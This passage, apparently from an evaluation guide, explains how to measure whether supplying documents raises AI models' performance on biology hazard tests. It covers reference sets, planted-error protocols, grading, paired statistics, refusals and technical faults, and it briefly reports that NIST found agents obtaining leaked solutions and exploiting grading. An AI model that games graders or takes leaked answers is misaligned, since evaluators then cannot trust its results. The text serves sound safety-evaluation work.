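Blocking a whole site, such as protocols.io, removes many legitimate protocols along with the answers. A real attacker can still read those protocols, so the model's score may be too low. Blocking single pages is more realistic but lets copies through. Wang and colleagues found leaked answers on homework sites, exam-preparation sites and forums, so blocking only the repository that hosts the test would have missed them. Unpublished tasks avoid this trade-off because no page contains the answers.

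Evaluators should also log every search and every page retrieved. *Agent2World* (2025) reports an audit that found no sequence of ten tokens shared by the retrieved pages and the correct solution, but a paraphrased answer would pass such a check. Wang and colleagues had a language model judge whether each page gave the answer away, and in one set it caught 83% of the cases that people had identified. Dong and colleagues instead block all internet access except to services that the task declares in advance, and they discard any run that tries to reach a blocked source.

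The main worry about a frozen library is that it may be too small or too convenient. Chen and colleagues added general web pages to theirs until it held 9.8 million documents, almost a hundred times its original size. Scores for the two models they tested moved by a few points, and the study's main conclusions held. *CORE* (2026) ran agents on about 6 million Wikipedia articles and on a much larger web collection of 553 million documents, which other researchers had built independently of the benchmark. Independence helps because nobody chose the pages with the questions in mind, though *CORE* still kept only questions that were answerable from the collection.

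For most hazard tests, the main score should come from a frozen library. A smaller run on the live web, with full logs, can show whether models find useful documents that the searchers missed. If they do, evaluators should update the library and rerun every model in the comparison on the new version.

### When the reference set is itself dangerous

Even if each document is public and fairly harmless alone, a collection that capable people have searched for, sorted and matched to a dangerous goal saves an attacker part of the work. The collection becomes more hazardous the better the evaluator follows the procedure above.

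The safest course is to run the whole procedure on a harmless analogue, as with other proxy tasks, but this makes the test less realistic. A harmless subject usually has more tutorials, clearer manuals and more people willing to answer questions. A person can therefore get further with the documents alone, which may make the model's uplift look too small. The clearer manuals may also make the model's open-book score look too high.

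Filtering of training data can also distort the result. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology text out of the training data for gpt-oss, and a model trained this way may have learned much more about the harmless analogue than about the dangerous subject. The documents would then help it less on the analogue, and the measured open-book gap would be too small. Evaluators can reduce these errors, though not eliminate them, by matching the analogue's documents to the real subject's in number, age, difficulty and how much they leave out.

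If an evaluation requires the real material, access controls can limit the danger. The evaluator can divide the search so that no searcher sees the whole collection, store the collection on a computer without an internet connection, and log everyone who opens it. Testing a model hosted by another company still means sending the documents to that company. Some models also refuse openly dangerous requests, and evaluators learn nothing about capability from a refusal to work with such material.

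Secrecy makes the test harder to check. Dong and colleagues describe each of their skill files only by its purpose and keep the text private, because the files belong to the people who wrote them. They also record a cryptographic hash of each task's inputs, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A hazard test could publish such hashes to prove that two models received the same documents. Readers still couldn't judge from the hashes whether the documents were any good, so at least one trusted outsider should read the full set.

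### Signs of a badly chosen set

The clearest sign that a reference set is unrealistic is that the person who picked the documents knew the answers. For BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues gave o3 each question and its answer and asked for supporting pages, and human annotators then checked and extended the results. This method suits a test of whether an agent can find evidence known to exist, but in a hazard test it would assume that the attacker's search had already succeeded. To check for this problem, the evaluator can give the goal to a searcher who has not seen the answers and see whether they find the gold document within the time budget.

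Other signs are visible in the collection or the test software:

- Nearly every document is useful. BrowseComp-Plus has about 6 supporting documents and 76 distractors per question, which is much closer to an ordinary search.
- A document states the answer, or a skill file contains commands that work only for the task in hand.
- The distractors come from unrelated subjects, or a language model wrote all of them to mislead.
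- The software cuts documents short. In the BrowseComp-Plus runs, the search tool returned only the first 512 tokens of each page, and letting GPT-4.1 open whole pages raised its score from 35.4% to 43.6%. Ying and colleagues shortened long inputs to 30,000 characters by removing the middle, so missing text may explain some of the losses they report.
- The same set serves for a novice and for a trained team.

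As a last check, the evaluator can swap in a collection that a different searcher made for the same attacker. If the score changes a lot, it depends heavily on who did the searching, and the evaluator should report the whole range of scores.

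## Writing tasks that need more than copying from the reference

Even with a realistic reference set, a test is poor if every answer is a sentence in one of the documents. Tasks can be of three kinds. In an **extraction** task, the model must find a fact that the document states. In an **application** task, it must use the document on a case the document does not mention. In a **noticing** task, it must identify what the document leaves out or gets wrong.

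Suppose the reference is this invented leaflet from a tin of floor varnish:

> Apply three coats. One litre covers 12 square metres with one coat. At 20 °C, wait 9 hours between coats. Double the wait for every 5 °C below 20 °C. Do not apply below 10 °C.

| Demand | Task | Answer | What the model must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | How long is the wait between coats at 20 °C? | 9 hours | Nothing |
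| Application | A hall of 24 square metres stays at 10 °C, and the first coat goes on at 8 a.m. on Friday. When can the third go on, and how much varnish does the whole job take? | 8 a.m. on Monday, and 6 litres | The working: two doublings make the wait 36 hours, and three coats triple the varnish |
| Noticing | (The evaluator has changed "below 20 °C" to "above 20 °C".) Which instruction is wrong? | The one about doubling the wait, because varnish dries more slowly in the cold | Knowledge of how varnish dries |

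A high extraction score is weak evidence that a model helps in practice, because anyone who holds the leaflet can read the 9 hours. High scores on the questions that O'Brien and colleagues generated from abstracts are weak evidence for the same reason. People get stuck when their floor is colder than the one in the leaflet, or when the leaflet is wrong.

Models can be far better at answering questions from supplied documents than at correcting faulty protocols. GPT-4.1 answered nearly all the BrowseComp-Plus questions when it had the supporting documents, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a much later model, fixed only 43.5% of the faults in a set of lab protocols. The two tests differ in subject and difficulty, so the scores are not directly comparable, but a developer who reported only the question-answering score would give a very different impression of a model's abilities.

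A few extraction tasks still belong in the test as a control. If the model can't find the 9 hours, the software may have cut the leaflet short. In that case, the model's failures on the harder tasks aren't evidence of poor reasoning.

### Planting an error in a protocol

The most common design in biology asks the model to find or fix a mistake that the evaluator has planted in a laboratory protocol. ProtocolQA, released in 2024, did this with multiple-choice answers, a format that *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes as a concession to easier grading. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions to require short written answers. Each one puts a gross error into a commonly published protocol, describes the failed result and asks how to fix the procedure (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). BioLP-bench similarly introduces a critical mistake and tests whether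 the model can identify the step responsible (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, *BenchBench-Protocol*, 2026).

The protocol in these tests is part of the question, like the soda bread recipe, so the tests are closed-book unless the model also gets a browser or a reference. An evaluator could make an open-book version by adding a methods textbook that explains what each step is for and checking whether the model connects the explanation to the fault.

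The main weakness of the design is that a model trained on the original protocol can spot a changed number without knowing why the number matters. OpenAI blocked websites, ran a classifier over the models' browsing records to flag cheating, and had staff review every flagged run, but these measures don't affect what a model remembers from training. One way to detect this kind of recall is to also plant changes that make no practical difference, such as a 12-minute rest in place of a 10-minute one. A model that objects to those too is probably comparing the text with a copy it remembers.

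Developers can also train models on the test format. In their simulated attack, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on BioLP-bench and on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions. They also had OpenAI's o3 model plant errors in protocols from the internet to make more practice material. Even after this training, gpt-oss stayed below the expert mark on debugging protocols. Scores on any of these training sets would be worthless as evidence about the model trained on them, so a report should state which public tests were used in training.

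ProtocolQA2, part of the LABBench2 suite, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Its 125 tasks use longer and more complex protocols. Laurent and colleagues took some protocols from public sources and let contracted experts submit their own, including unpublished ones. The expert introduces a change, such as a different incubation temperature, that would cause an unambiguous failure, and then describes a hypothetical bad result. In some tasks, the model has to find the error in the document's published form, such as a PDF. The prompt asks for a single important error because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes, and a long enough list is likely to include the right one.

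OpenAI added TroubleshootingBench, the uncontaminated protocol-debugging test described earlier, after outside experts had reviewed the company's plans for gpt-oss. It has three questions on each of 52 unpublished procedures, 156 in all. The planted errors are mistakes in carrying out a step, such as using a poor method to homogenise tissue. They are subtler than ProtocolQA's, and finding them depends more on hands-on experience.

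The 80th-percentile score of 36.4% comes from only twelve experts, all with PhDs. It is roughly the third-best score, so one expert's unusually good or bad day could move it by several points. Wallace and colleagues note that the experts answered only one question per protocol, or 52 in total, and that the models in their study answered the same 52. A model's score on all 156 questions would not be strictly comparable with the experts' score.

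In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.0% on TroubleshootingBench, well above the expert mark, and 43.5% on the open-ended ProtocolQA, below the expert mark of 54%. If the model succeeded mainly through memory, it might be expected to do better against the experts on ProtocolQA, which uses published protocols, than on TroubleshootingBench. The result is therefore mild evidence against memorisation, though different experts set the two marks, and the ProtocolQA group may have known the common protocols well. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October, still includes both tests.

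A question that describes a failed result also signals that something is wrong. Someone following a faulty protocol gets no such warning until the experiment fails. A stricter test of whether models notice errors would mix correct protocols with faulty ones, ask whether anything needs changing, and count false alarms as well as missed errors. A model that made unnecessary changes to half of the correct protocols would be a poor guide for a novice, and the existing designs would not detect this.

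### Tasks from real changes and unpublished results

A planted error is an expert's guess at what goes wrong in a laboratory. In practice, scientists also change protocols depending on which reagents are in stock, what equipment is free and how the last experiment turned out. Sivakumar and colleagues therefore compared published protocols with versions that scientists had adapted on Benchling, a software platform for laboratory work, and turned the differences into questions and marking schemes. BenchBench-Protocol has 149 such tasks, drawn from 96 published protocols.

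The model receives the published protocol and a request written the way a scientist might put it to a chatbot, and it can search the web. It has to propose or assess a change and work out the effect on later steps. The tasks mainly test application, but in 38 the main job is to check a plan for missing or misordered steps, and in 29 it is to explain a failure. Another 23 concern record-keeping, such as which lot numbers to write down. An evaluator adapting the design for a hazard test would probably drop those 23, since an attacker has little need for good records.

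Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Models did better at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence than at questions that depended on an expert's sense of the most likely cause or the best approach. No human experts took the test, so it is unclear whether a typical scientist would score above or below 59.2%. The researchers also selected difficult tasks, so the scores may understate how useful the models are for routine adjustments.

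The answers are harder to find online than ProtocolQA's because they come from scientists' own modified protocols. But each answer records what one scientist did, and other choices may have been just as sensible. A marking scheme based on that answer could penalise a good alternative, so expert reviewers have to catch such cases.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a related test, Labwork Bench, which uses proprietary data and requires the model to link changes in real protocols to their outcomes. GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version with further training in the life sciences, scored 63.2%. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 routine tasks that supply raw experimental data, which are messier than the images researchers choose for their papers.

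OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers Bio-Probe, a test whose answers are not in any document. According to the passage quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the test uses 21 experimental results that seven academics obtained in 2025 or 2026 and have not yet shared publicly. The model receives the context of an experiment and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. OpenAI wants to know whether a model could help researchers decide which hypotheses to test.

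Models can't copy answers in Bio-Probe, but luck has a large influence on their scores. If each of the 21 results produced one yes-or-no prediction, random guessing would get at least 14 right about 9% of the time. If the academics mostly contributed hypotheses that held up, a model could also do well by always predicting success. OpenAI describes the test as exploratory, and 21 results are too few to support much stronger conclusions.

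| Test | What the evaluator supplies | What the model must contribute | Protection against contamination | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | A published protocol with a gross error, and the failed result | The fix | Blocked websites and reviewed browsing records | Short answers marked by GPT-4o |
| BioLP-bench | A protocol with a critical mistake | The step responsible | Little for models trained on it | Whether the model identifies the step |
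| ProtocolQA2 | A longer protocol with an error, and a hypothetical bad result | The one error that explains it | Some unpublished protocols | A free answer naming a single error |
| TroubleshootingBench | An expert's own procedure, a slip in carrying it out and the outcome | The cause and correction, often from hands-on knowledge | Procedures that are not online | Short answers, with 12 experts for comparison |
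| BenchBench-Protocol | A published protocol, a scientist's request and web search | A sound change and its effects on later steps | Answers taken from scientists' own modified versions | A weighted marking scheme applied by GPT-5.6 Terra |
| Bio-Probe | The context of an unpublished experiment, and a hypothesis | A probability | Results not yet shared publicly | The probability set against the actual result |

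### Checking each item

A model should not be able to answer the question without the document, so the evaluator removes the leaflet and asks again. The wait in the varnish leaflet is 9 hours partly because a model might guess 12 or 24. Laurent and colleagues gave the people writing their literature questions a strict version of this rule: only the named source should contain the answer, and if the question is about a figure, the paper's main text should not reveal the answer.

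To check a planted-error item, the evaluator removes the protocol and leaves the description of the failure. Suppose a draft item about the varnish asks why the second coat peeled off in sheets, and the intended answer is that the leaflet omits sanding. An experienced decorator would suggest sanding after hearing only the complaint, so the item tests general knowledge and can be answered without the leaflet.

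However, deleting every item that fails this check can distort the open-book gap. If the evaluator drops all the questions a model answers unaided, that model's closed-book score falls to around zero and its gap grows, regardless of how much the documents help. It is safer to filter with a model that is not in the comparison, or to keep the items and report them separately.

**Can a non-expert copy the answer?** The test is to give someone with no training the document, its search function and a few minutes. If that person answers correctly, the item is an extraction task, whatever its author intended. Searching the document for the answer is a useful first check. Neither "Monday" nor "6 litres" appears in the leaflet, for example. But a search would miss a paraphrase of the answer, so a person should still try the item.

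**Do experts agree on the answer?** The peeling varnish example also fails this test, because one decorator would blame the missing sanding and another would suspect old floor wax. For BenchBench-Protocol, at least two reviewers with PhDs and three years' experience as scientists rated each task. Sivakumar and colleagues kept only tasks that received one of the top two ratings for relevance, soundness, accuracy of the marking scheme and overall quality. These ratings show that the reviewers approved of the answer after seeing it, but not that they would have reached it themselves, which is a harder test.

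OpenAI's multiple-choice set on hands-on laboratory knowledge gives some idea of how often experts fail that harder test. Wallace and colleagues report that the experts' most common response scored 80% on the set's 60 questions, so it differed from the official answer on about 12. Some of those questions are obscure by design, and the experts may not have known the answers. Others may have a wrong or disputed official answer.

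The low expert scores on TroubleshootingBench raise the same doubt. Most of the twelve experts scored below 36.4%, either because the questions are very hard or because many failures have several plausible causes and the marking accepts only one. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 and suggests the test may be saturated, meaning models have reached the highest score they are likely to get. GPT-6 Astra later scored almost the same, which fits that suggestion. A test that saturates near half marks probably contains many questions whose official answer no one can reliably infer. To find them, the evaluator can show each expert the official answer afterwards and ask whether it is clearly better than their own.

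To check whether the answer options give away the answer, the evaluator shows the model the options without the question or the document. A score well above chance means that the wording leaks the answer, as option length does in WMDP's biology questions. Asking for several choices at once makes guessing harder. In a virology test that OpenAI uses, each question has between four and ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every true one and no false ones. Four statements allow 15 possible selections, and ten allow 1,023. Removing the options, as OpenAI did with ProtocolQA, solves the problem, but someone then has to judge free-text answers.

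### Grading free answers

For an application task, a marking scheme with several weighted criteria usually works better than a single right answer. In BenchBench-Protocol, each criterion earns 0, 1 or 2, where 1 is partial credit, and has a weight for its importance. The grading model sees one criterion at a time, so that a good answer on one point does not colour its judgement of the next. If *s* is the mark for a criterion and *w* its weight, then:

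Score = sum of (*w* × *s*) ÷ sum of (*w* × 2)

For the hall floor, the evaluator might give the 36-hour wait a weight of 3, the Monday start a weight of 2 and the 6 litres a weight of 1. One answer gets the wait right (2), miscounts the days but shows sensible working (1), and forgets to multiply the varnish by three (0). Its score is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) ÷ (6 × 2) = 8 ÷ 12, or 67%.

A decorator who follows that answer will run out of varnish after one coat. A single wrong step can also ruin a laboratory procedure, so a set of answers that averages 67% may contain very few that work. A hazard test should mark which criteria are essential and report how often the model meets all of them.

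The choice of grader can shift scores considerably. Sivakumar and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Terra to mark all the tasks and Claude Opus 5 to re-mark 20 of them. The two gave the same mark 81.2% of the time and were almost never more than one level apart, but Opus raised the average from 41.4% to 47.1%. The increase was largest for Opus's own answers, from 55.0% to 65.6%. The paper describes the differences between graders as not significant, yet the confidence interval for the increase excludes zero for all nine models. The five best models stayed in the same order, so the choice of grader matters less for ranking models than for deciding whether one has crossed a fixed threshold. Subject experts should mark a sample of the answers, especially those close to the threshold.

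Evaluations also need a rule for scoring refusals. BenchBench-Protocol scores them as zero, which lowered the result for Gemini 3.6 Flash, which refused 7.1% of requests. Scoring refusals as zero is reasonable in a test of usefulness, but in a hazard test it treats unwillingness as inability, and a user may be able to get around the refusal. OpenAI therefore reports two figures for its laboratory-knowledge questions, one as marked and one that counts every refusal or partial answer as correct. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 65% and 83.8%, one below the 80% mark and one above it. The higher figure is an upper limit, because the model would surely have got some of those questions wrong. A version of the model without refusal training would give a better estimate.

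Sources disagree about what the 54% expert score on ProtocolQA measures. In 2025 OpenAI called it a "consensus" score and gave 42% as the median expert's score, but Wallace and colleagues and the GPT-5.6 card both call it the 80th percentile. A consensus score pools the experts' answers, whereas a percentile ranks individuals, and the two can differ a lot. On the laboratory-knowledge questions, the consensus score was 80%, while the 80th-percentile expert scored 63%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5% on ProtocolQA, below OpenAI's 54% mark but slightly above the median PhD scientist's 42%.

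## Running matched conditions and calculating the gap

Once the documents and questions are ready, the evaluator asks the model every question several times, changing only what the model is given to read. A full run has six conditions. The table shows them for the varnish leaflet and the question of when the third coat can go on in a hall at 10 °C. The correct answer is 8 a.m. on Monday.

| Condition | What the model gets with the question | Compare with | What the difference isolates |
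|---|---|---|---|
| No document | Nothing | | |
| Gold document | The varnish leaflet | No document | The open-book gap |
| Irrelevant document | A leaflet of equal length about wallpaper | No document | The effect of extra text, whatever its content |
| Gold document among distractors | The varnish leaflet mixed in with leaflets on paint, wax and wood glue | Gold document | The cost of picking out the right document |
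| Retrieval | A search tool and a library that holds the leaflet | Gold document among distractors | The cost of having to search |
| Planted error | The varnish leaflet with the 9-hour wait changed to 6 | Gold document | Whether the answers depend on the document |

Testing with an irrelevant document separates the effect of the gold document's content from the effect of adding text to the prompt. Suppose a model scores 30% with no document, 26% with an irrelevant one and 75% with the gold document. The gap between the no-document and gold-document scores is 45 points. But the extra text alone lowered the score by 4 points, so the gold document's content raised it by 49. The evaluator can usually find irrelevant documents in the test itself, by pairing each question with another question's gold document of about the same length.

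In the planted-error condition, a 6-hour wait doubles twice to 24 hours, so the third coat can go on at 8 a.m. on Sunday. A model that answers Sunday has used the leaflet, while one that still answers Monday got the answer elsewhere, perhaps from memory of the original. Unlike the errors in noticing tasks, the change should be impossible for any reader to detect, because this condition tests only whether the model reads the document.

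LABBench2 includes part of this design. Laurent and colleagues wrote 101 questions about figures in scientific papers and 100 about tables, and ran each in three versions. The model received an image of the figure or table, the whole paper as a PDF, or nothing, in which case it had to find the paper. Scores were highest with the image, lower with the PDF, and lowest when the model had to find the paper. The benchmark had no condition with an irrelevant document of the same length, so it can't show how much of the drop from image to PDF came from the paper's length and how much from the difficulty of locating the figure or table.

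### Keeping everything else the same

Official guidance on running such tests is recent, and some of it is still in draft. NIST, the US standards institute, announced a draft guide in January 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). A second NIST draft, on measuring uplift, is open for comment until 22 February 2027 (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026; "SI" is the US government's current term for AI). AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union have completed a guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). The UK's AISI announced it in July, together with its own engineering handbook (*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). The network's guide covers automated tests but not agents, trials with people or the interpretation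 of results. It has no advice on supplying documents, so an evaluator has to adapt its general rules.

Grading must be identical across everything being compared, while prompts may differ if the aim is to get the model's best performance. The closed-book and open-book prompts can therefore differ, but each needs the same amount of work. If the evaluator spends a week improving the open-book prompt and an afternoon on the closed-book prompt, part of the gap reflects the difference in effort.

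The guide describes tuning a prompt on the questions used for the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends three separate sets: two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the total for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. At those percentages, a final set of 200 questions would require a total of about 670 to 1,000. However, the guide calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the sets matters more. In an open-book test, all the questions on one document should go into the same set, so that the evaluator doesn't tune the prompt on documents that also appear in the final test.

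Evaluators should keep the model version, the company serving it, the reasoning effort and the number of attempts the same in every condition. They should start a new conversation for each question, and the grader should not know which condition an answer came from. It is also better to alternate between conditions than to finish one before starting the next, because the company may change how it serves the model during the run, and alternating means the change would affect all conditions about equally.

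Answers vary between runs, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, so each question needs several attempts. Two hundred questions in six conditions with five attempts each come to 6,000 answers. An evaluator who can't collect that many could run the no-document, gold and irrelevant conditions in full and the other three on a subset of the questions. A trial run of a few questions in every condition is enough to catch many faults.

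### Calculating the gap

In this invented example, a test has 200 questions, four on each of 50 documents. The model answers each question once with no document and once with the gold document.

| | Right with document | Wrong with document | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without document | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Wrong without document | 95 | 45 | 140 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The closed-book score is 60 ÷ 200 = 30% and the open-book score is 150 ÷ 200 = 75%, so the gap is 45 percentage points. To see how precise this estimate is, the evaluator calculates a 95% interval from the change on each question.

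1. Give each question +1 if only the open-book answer was right, −1 if only the closed-book answer was right, and 0 if the two results were the same. There are 95 questions with +1, 5 with −1 and 100 with 0.
2. The average change is (95 − 5) ÷ 200 = 0.45.
3. The squared changes add up to 100, so the variance is (100 − 200 × 0.45²) ÷ 199 = 59.5 ÷ 199 = 0.299.
4. The standard error is √(0.299 ÷ 200) = 0.0387, or 3.87 points.
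5. The interval extends 1.96 × 3.87 = 7.6 points either side of the gap, from 37.4 to 52.6.

This calculation is paired because it compares each question's scores in the two conditions. Treating the scores as coming from different questions would give ±8.7 points. Pairing helps when questions that are hard in one condition tend to be hard in the other, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains for comparisons of two models. Here that tendency is weak, and pairing improves precision about as much as adding a third more questions would. The gain can be much larger, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which paired analysis was several times more powerful.

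If the model attempts each question several times, the change can be a fraction. For example, if it answers a question correctly in three of five attempts with the document and one of five without it, the change is 0.4. The remaining steps are the same.

The recovery rate is the share of closed-book failures that the document puts right:

Recovery rate = right only with the document ÷ wrong without it = 95 ÷ 140 = 68%

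The share of closed-book failures that a model recovers when given the document is useful for comparing models that start from different levels. A model that goes from 85% to 95% has a gap of only 10 points, but if it still gets right every question it answered correctly without the document, it has recovered 10 of every 15 failures, or 67%. If another model with a different gap recovers a similar share, the document helped both models about equally often on the questions they had failed without it.

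The recovery rate leaves out questions the model answered correctly without the document but incorrectly with it (5 of 60 here, or 8%), so the evaluator should report those too. It also includes failures that the model would have corrected by chance on a second try. To estimate how many, the evaluator can run the closed-book condition twice and calculate a "recovery rate" between the two runs. If 14 of the 140 failures become correct on the second closed-book run, the open-book recovery rate should be compared with 10%. *A Calibrated Instrument* uses the same kind of check, comparing two samples from an unchanged model.

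### Questions that share a document

The ±7.6-point margin was calculated as if the 200 questions were independent, but they come in groups of four that share a document. How clearly a document is written may affect the gain on all four of its questions, so the test contains less information than 200 unrelated questions would.

The adjustment depends on how alike the changes are for questions on the same document, measured by a correlation that is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. With an assumed correlation of 0.3 and four questions per document:

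Design effect = 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.9

Adjusted standard error = 3.87 × √1.9 = 5.33 points

Adjusted interval = 1.96 × 5.33 = ±10.4 points

The gap is still 45 points, but the interval now runs from 34.6 to 55.4. The 200 questions carry about as much information as 105 independent ones (200 ÷ 1.9). If the correlation were 1, they would carry only as much information as 50 independent questions, one per document.

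In a real test, the evaluator can use the results instead of assuming a correlation. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for this. For every pair of questions on the same document, it multiplies one question's difference from the average by the other's. It then adds up these products, divides by the square of the number of questions, and adds the result to the square of the ordinary standard error. The square root of that total is the adjusted standard error. The Python library described in *evalci* (2026) uses another method. It draws whole documents at random, with repeats allowed, recalculates the gap each time, and measures how much the gap varies over thousands of draws.

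Ignoring the groups would make the standard error in this example 27% too small. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a finding that typical evaluation software produces standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small.

The grouping also affects how to spend money on a larger test. Doubling the number of questions on the same 50 documents narrows the interval from ±10.4 to only ±9.4 points. Adding another 50 documents with four questions each narrows it to ±7.4.

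A small test can easily miss a gap that matters. Suppose the document changes 15% of answers from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong, for a true gap of 10 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, the evaluator needs about 150 independent questions, or about 283 in groups of four with the same correlation. Finding "no significant gap" with 60 questions is therefore very little evidence that the gap is small. Anyone claiming that documents barely help should decide in advance how large a gap would matter, then check that the upper end of the confidence interval is below that size.

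The intervals above are for accuracy across all the questions that someone might have written about similar documents, which is what a hazard test normally aims to measure. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a statistical guide from February 2026, calls this generalized accuracy and distinguishes it from benchmark accuracy, the model's performance on these particular questions. The interval for benchmark accuracy is narrower because it excludes uncertainty from the choice of questions. A clear difference between two models on a fixed set of questions may not be good evidence that they would differ on a new set. More attempts per question reduce the noise in the model's answers but cannot make up for having too few documents.

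### Breaking down a retrieval score

A retrieval score depends on whether the model finds the document and on what it does in either case:

Score = P(found) × P(right given found) + P(not found) × P(right given not found)

Suppose the model finds the gold document for 60% of questions. It answers 75% of those correctly, and 30% of the rest:

Score = 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.45 + 0.12 = 57%

If the search always succeeded, the score would be 75%, so failed searches lower the score by 18 points. Another model might find the document 90% of the time but answer only 60% of those questions correctly. Its score would also be 57%, since 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.57. An evaluator who published only the 57% would hide that the first model is considerably more useful to an attacker who already holds the documents.

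The evaluator needs to define "found" before the run. A document can appear in search results without the model opening it, so it makes sense to log both when a document appears and when the model opens it. The evaluator should also measure the success rates with and without the document in the retrieval run. Using 75% and 30% from the gold and no-document conditions is a rough approximation, because questions whose documents are easy to find may also be easier to answer. Misleading pages from a failed search can also lower the score. If they cut the success rate without the document from 30% to 20%, the first model's score falls to 53%.

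### What a small gap can mean

A gap of 3 points is not reassuring in itself, because it has several possible causes with very different implications for risk.

| Cause | Pattern in the scores | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The model already has the knowledge | Closed-book score is high | Answers stay right in the planted-error condition, and the gap opens on unpublished documents |
| The model does not use the document | Both scores are low, and the gold and irrelevant documents give the same score | Answers do not change in the planted-error condition |
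| The test has reached its ceiling | Both scores are near the highest that anyone achieves | The gap returns with harder questions |
| The reference set is poor | Both scores are low | Answers follow the planted error, but a person with the document cannot answer either |

A small gap is most worrying when the model already knows the material, because it can then help someone who has no documents. An evaluator who looked only at the gap would miss this. If the gap is small because the model didn't use the document, the test may have underestimated the model, since a better prompt or a different file format might make the document useful.

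The planted-error condition is the best way to tell whether the model didn't use the document or the document was poor, since both scores are low in either case. If the model changes its answer from Monday to Sunday when the leaflet changes, it is clearly reading the leaflet, and the evaluator should look for what the document lacks. If the answers don't change and the closed-book score is high, the model may have read the leaflet but relied on its own knowledge instead. A simple extraction question, such as what waiting time the leaflet gives for 20 °C, will show whether it read the text.

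Gains and losses can also cancel out. If a document changes 30 of 200 answers from wrong to right and 24 from right to wrong, the gap is 3 percentage points, the same as if it had corrected 6 answers and changed nothing else. The paired table shows which of these happened. If the irrelevant document also causes many losses, the extra length is probably the problem, and shorter extracts may produce a much larger gap.

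### Refusals

Supplying reference material can change how often a model refuses, which distorts the gap. Suppose a model answers all 200 questions in the closed-book condition and scores 30%. With the documents, it refuses 40 questions and gets 120 of the other 160 right. If refusals count as wrong, the open-book score is 60% and the gap is 30 points. If the evaluator excludes refusals, the score is 75% and the gap appears to be 45 points. But the 160 questions may be easier than the 40 it refused, so a fair comparison subtracts the closed-book score on the same 160 questions.

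The evaluator should therefore report the refusal rate for each condition, the score with refusals counted as wrong, and the gap on questions the model answered in both conditions. This gap becomes unreliable if the model refuses most of the test. When SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, two other models scored higher than GPT-5.5 on some tests once SecureBio excluded refusals. But those two models had refused between about 35% and 90% of the questions, so their scores covered only a non-random subset.

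A model can also refuse and still give part of a correct answer, as happened in some of SecureBio's runs. On several tasks, the score was higher than the share of runs without a refusal. SecureBio's corrected figures leave out every run with a refusal, even those that earned marks. It is better to record, for every answer, both whether the model refused and what mark the content deserves. The safeguards must also be the same in every condition. In their reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to specify which safeguards were active.

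### Technical faults

Most technical faults affect some conditions more than others, so they change the gap as well as the scores.

When software truncates long files, the model fails mostly on long documents and on facts near the end. An evaluator can check for this by adding a harmless sentence to the last page of each file, such as "The delivery van is green", and asking the model what colour the van is. Companies that host the same model may also allow different input lengths, so a long document can exceed the limit on some services. Closed-book questions are short enough to avoid both problems, so only the open-book score falls and the measured gap is too small.

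Unreadable files produce a similar pattern, but the score recovers if the evaluator pastes in the same material as text. Laurent and colleagues gave models DNA sequences either in the prompt or as files. On one set of tasks, models that could open the files performed nearly the same both ways. GPT-5.2 Pro could not accept the right file types through the interface they used, which made its file score artificially low. A reader who missed the note under the chart could mistake this for a weakness in the model. Scores can also differ between formats without any fault. On another set of tasks, two models with tools seemed to do better when the sequences, which were often very long, came as files.

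Leaked answers usually raise the closed-book score and so shrink the gap. A model with access to a computer might find the reference folder from an earlier open-book run or a leftover file of solutions. NIST used a language model to search the logs of its own agent tests and found cases where agents had obtained solutions and others where they had exploited the grading. People then checked each successful case. Using a clean machine for every attempt prevents the simplest leaks. It is a good warning sign of a leak if a model in the irrelevant-document condition correctly answers questions that nobody could answer from general knowledge. NIST also suggests that test developers share written solutions only on request and that evaluators share their logs so that others can check the conditions were consistent. In a hazard test, evaluators may have to share the logs with a trusted outsider instead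 of the public.

Weak elicitation tends to lower every score, including those on the extraction questions that serve as controls, and a poorly configured or compressed model can have the same effect. The International Network recommends running the small exploratory set first and comparing the results with the developer's published scores. If a model that should score about 60% scores 35%, the evaluator needs to find out why before testing any documents.

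Average scores will not reveal all of these problems, so someone has to read the transcripts, starting with the failures and the surprising successes. After fixing a fault, the evaluator should rerun the affected questions in every condition, because a new open-book answer is no longer matched with an old closed-book one. The evaluator should do this whether or not the first result was welcome.

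## Open-book and closed-book results in biology

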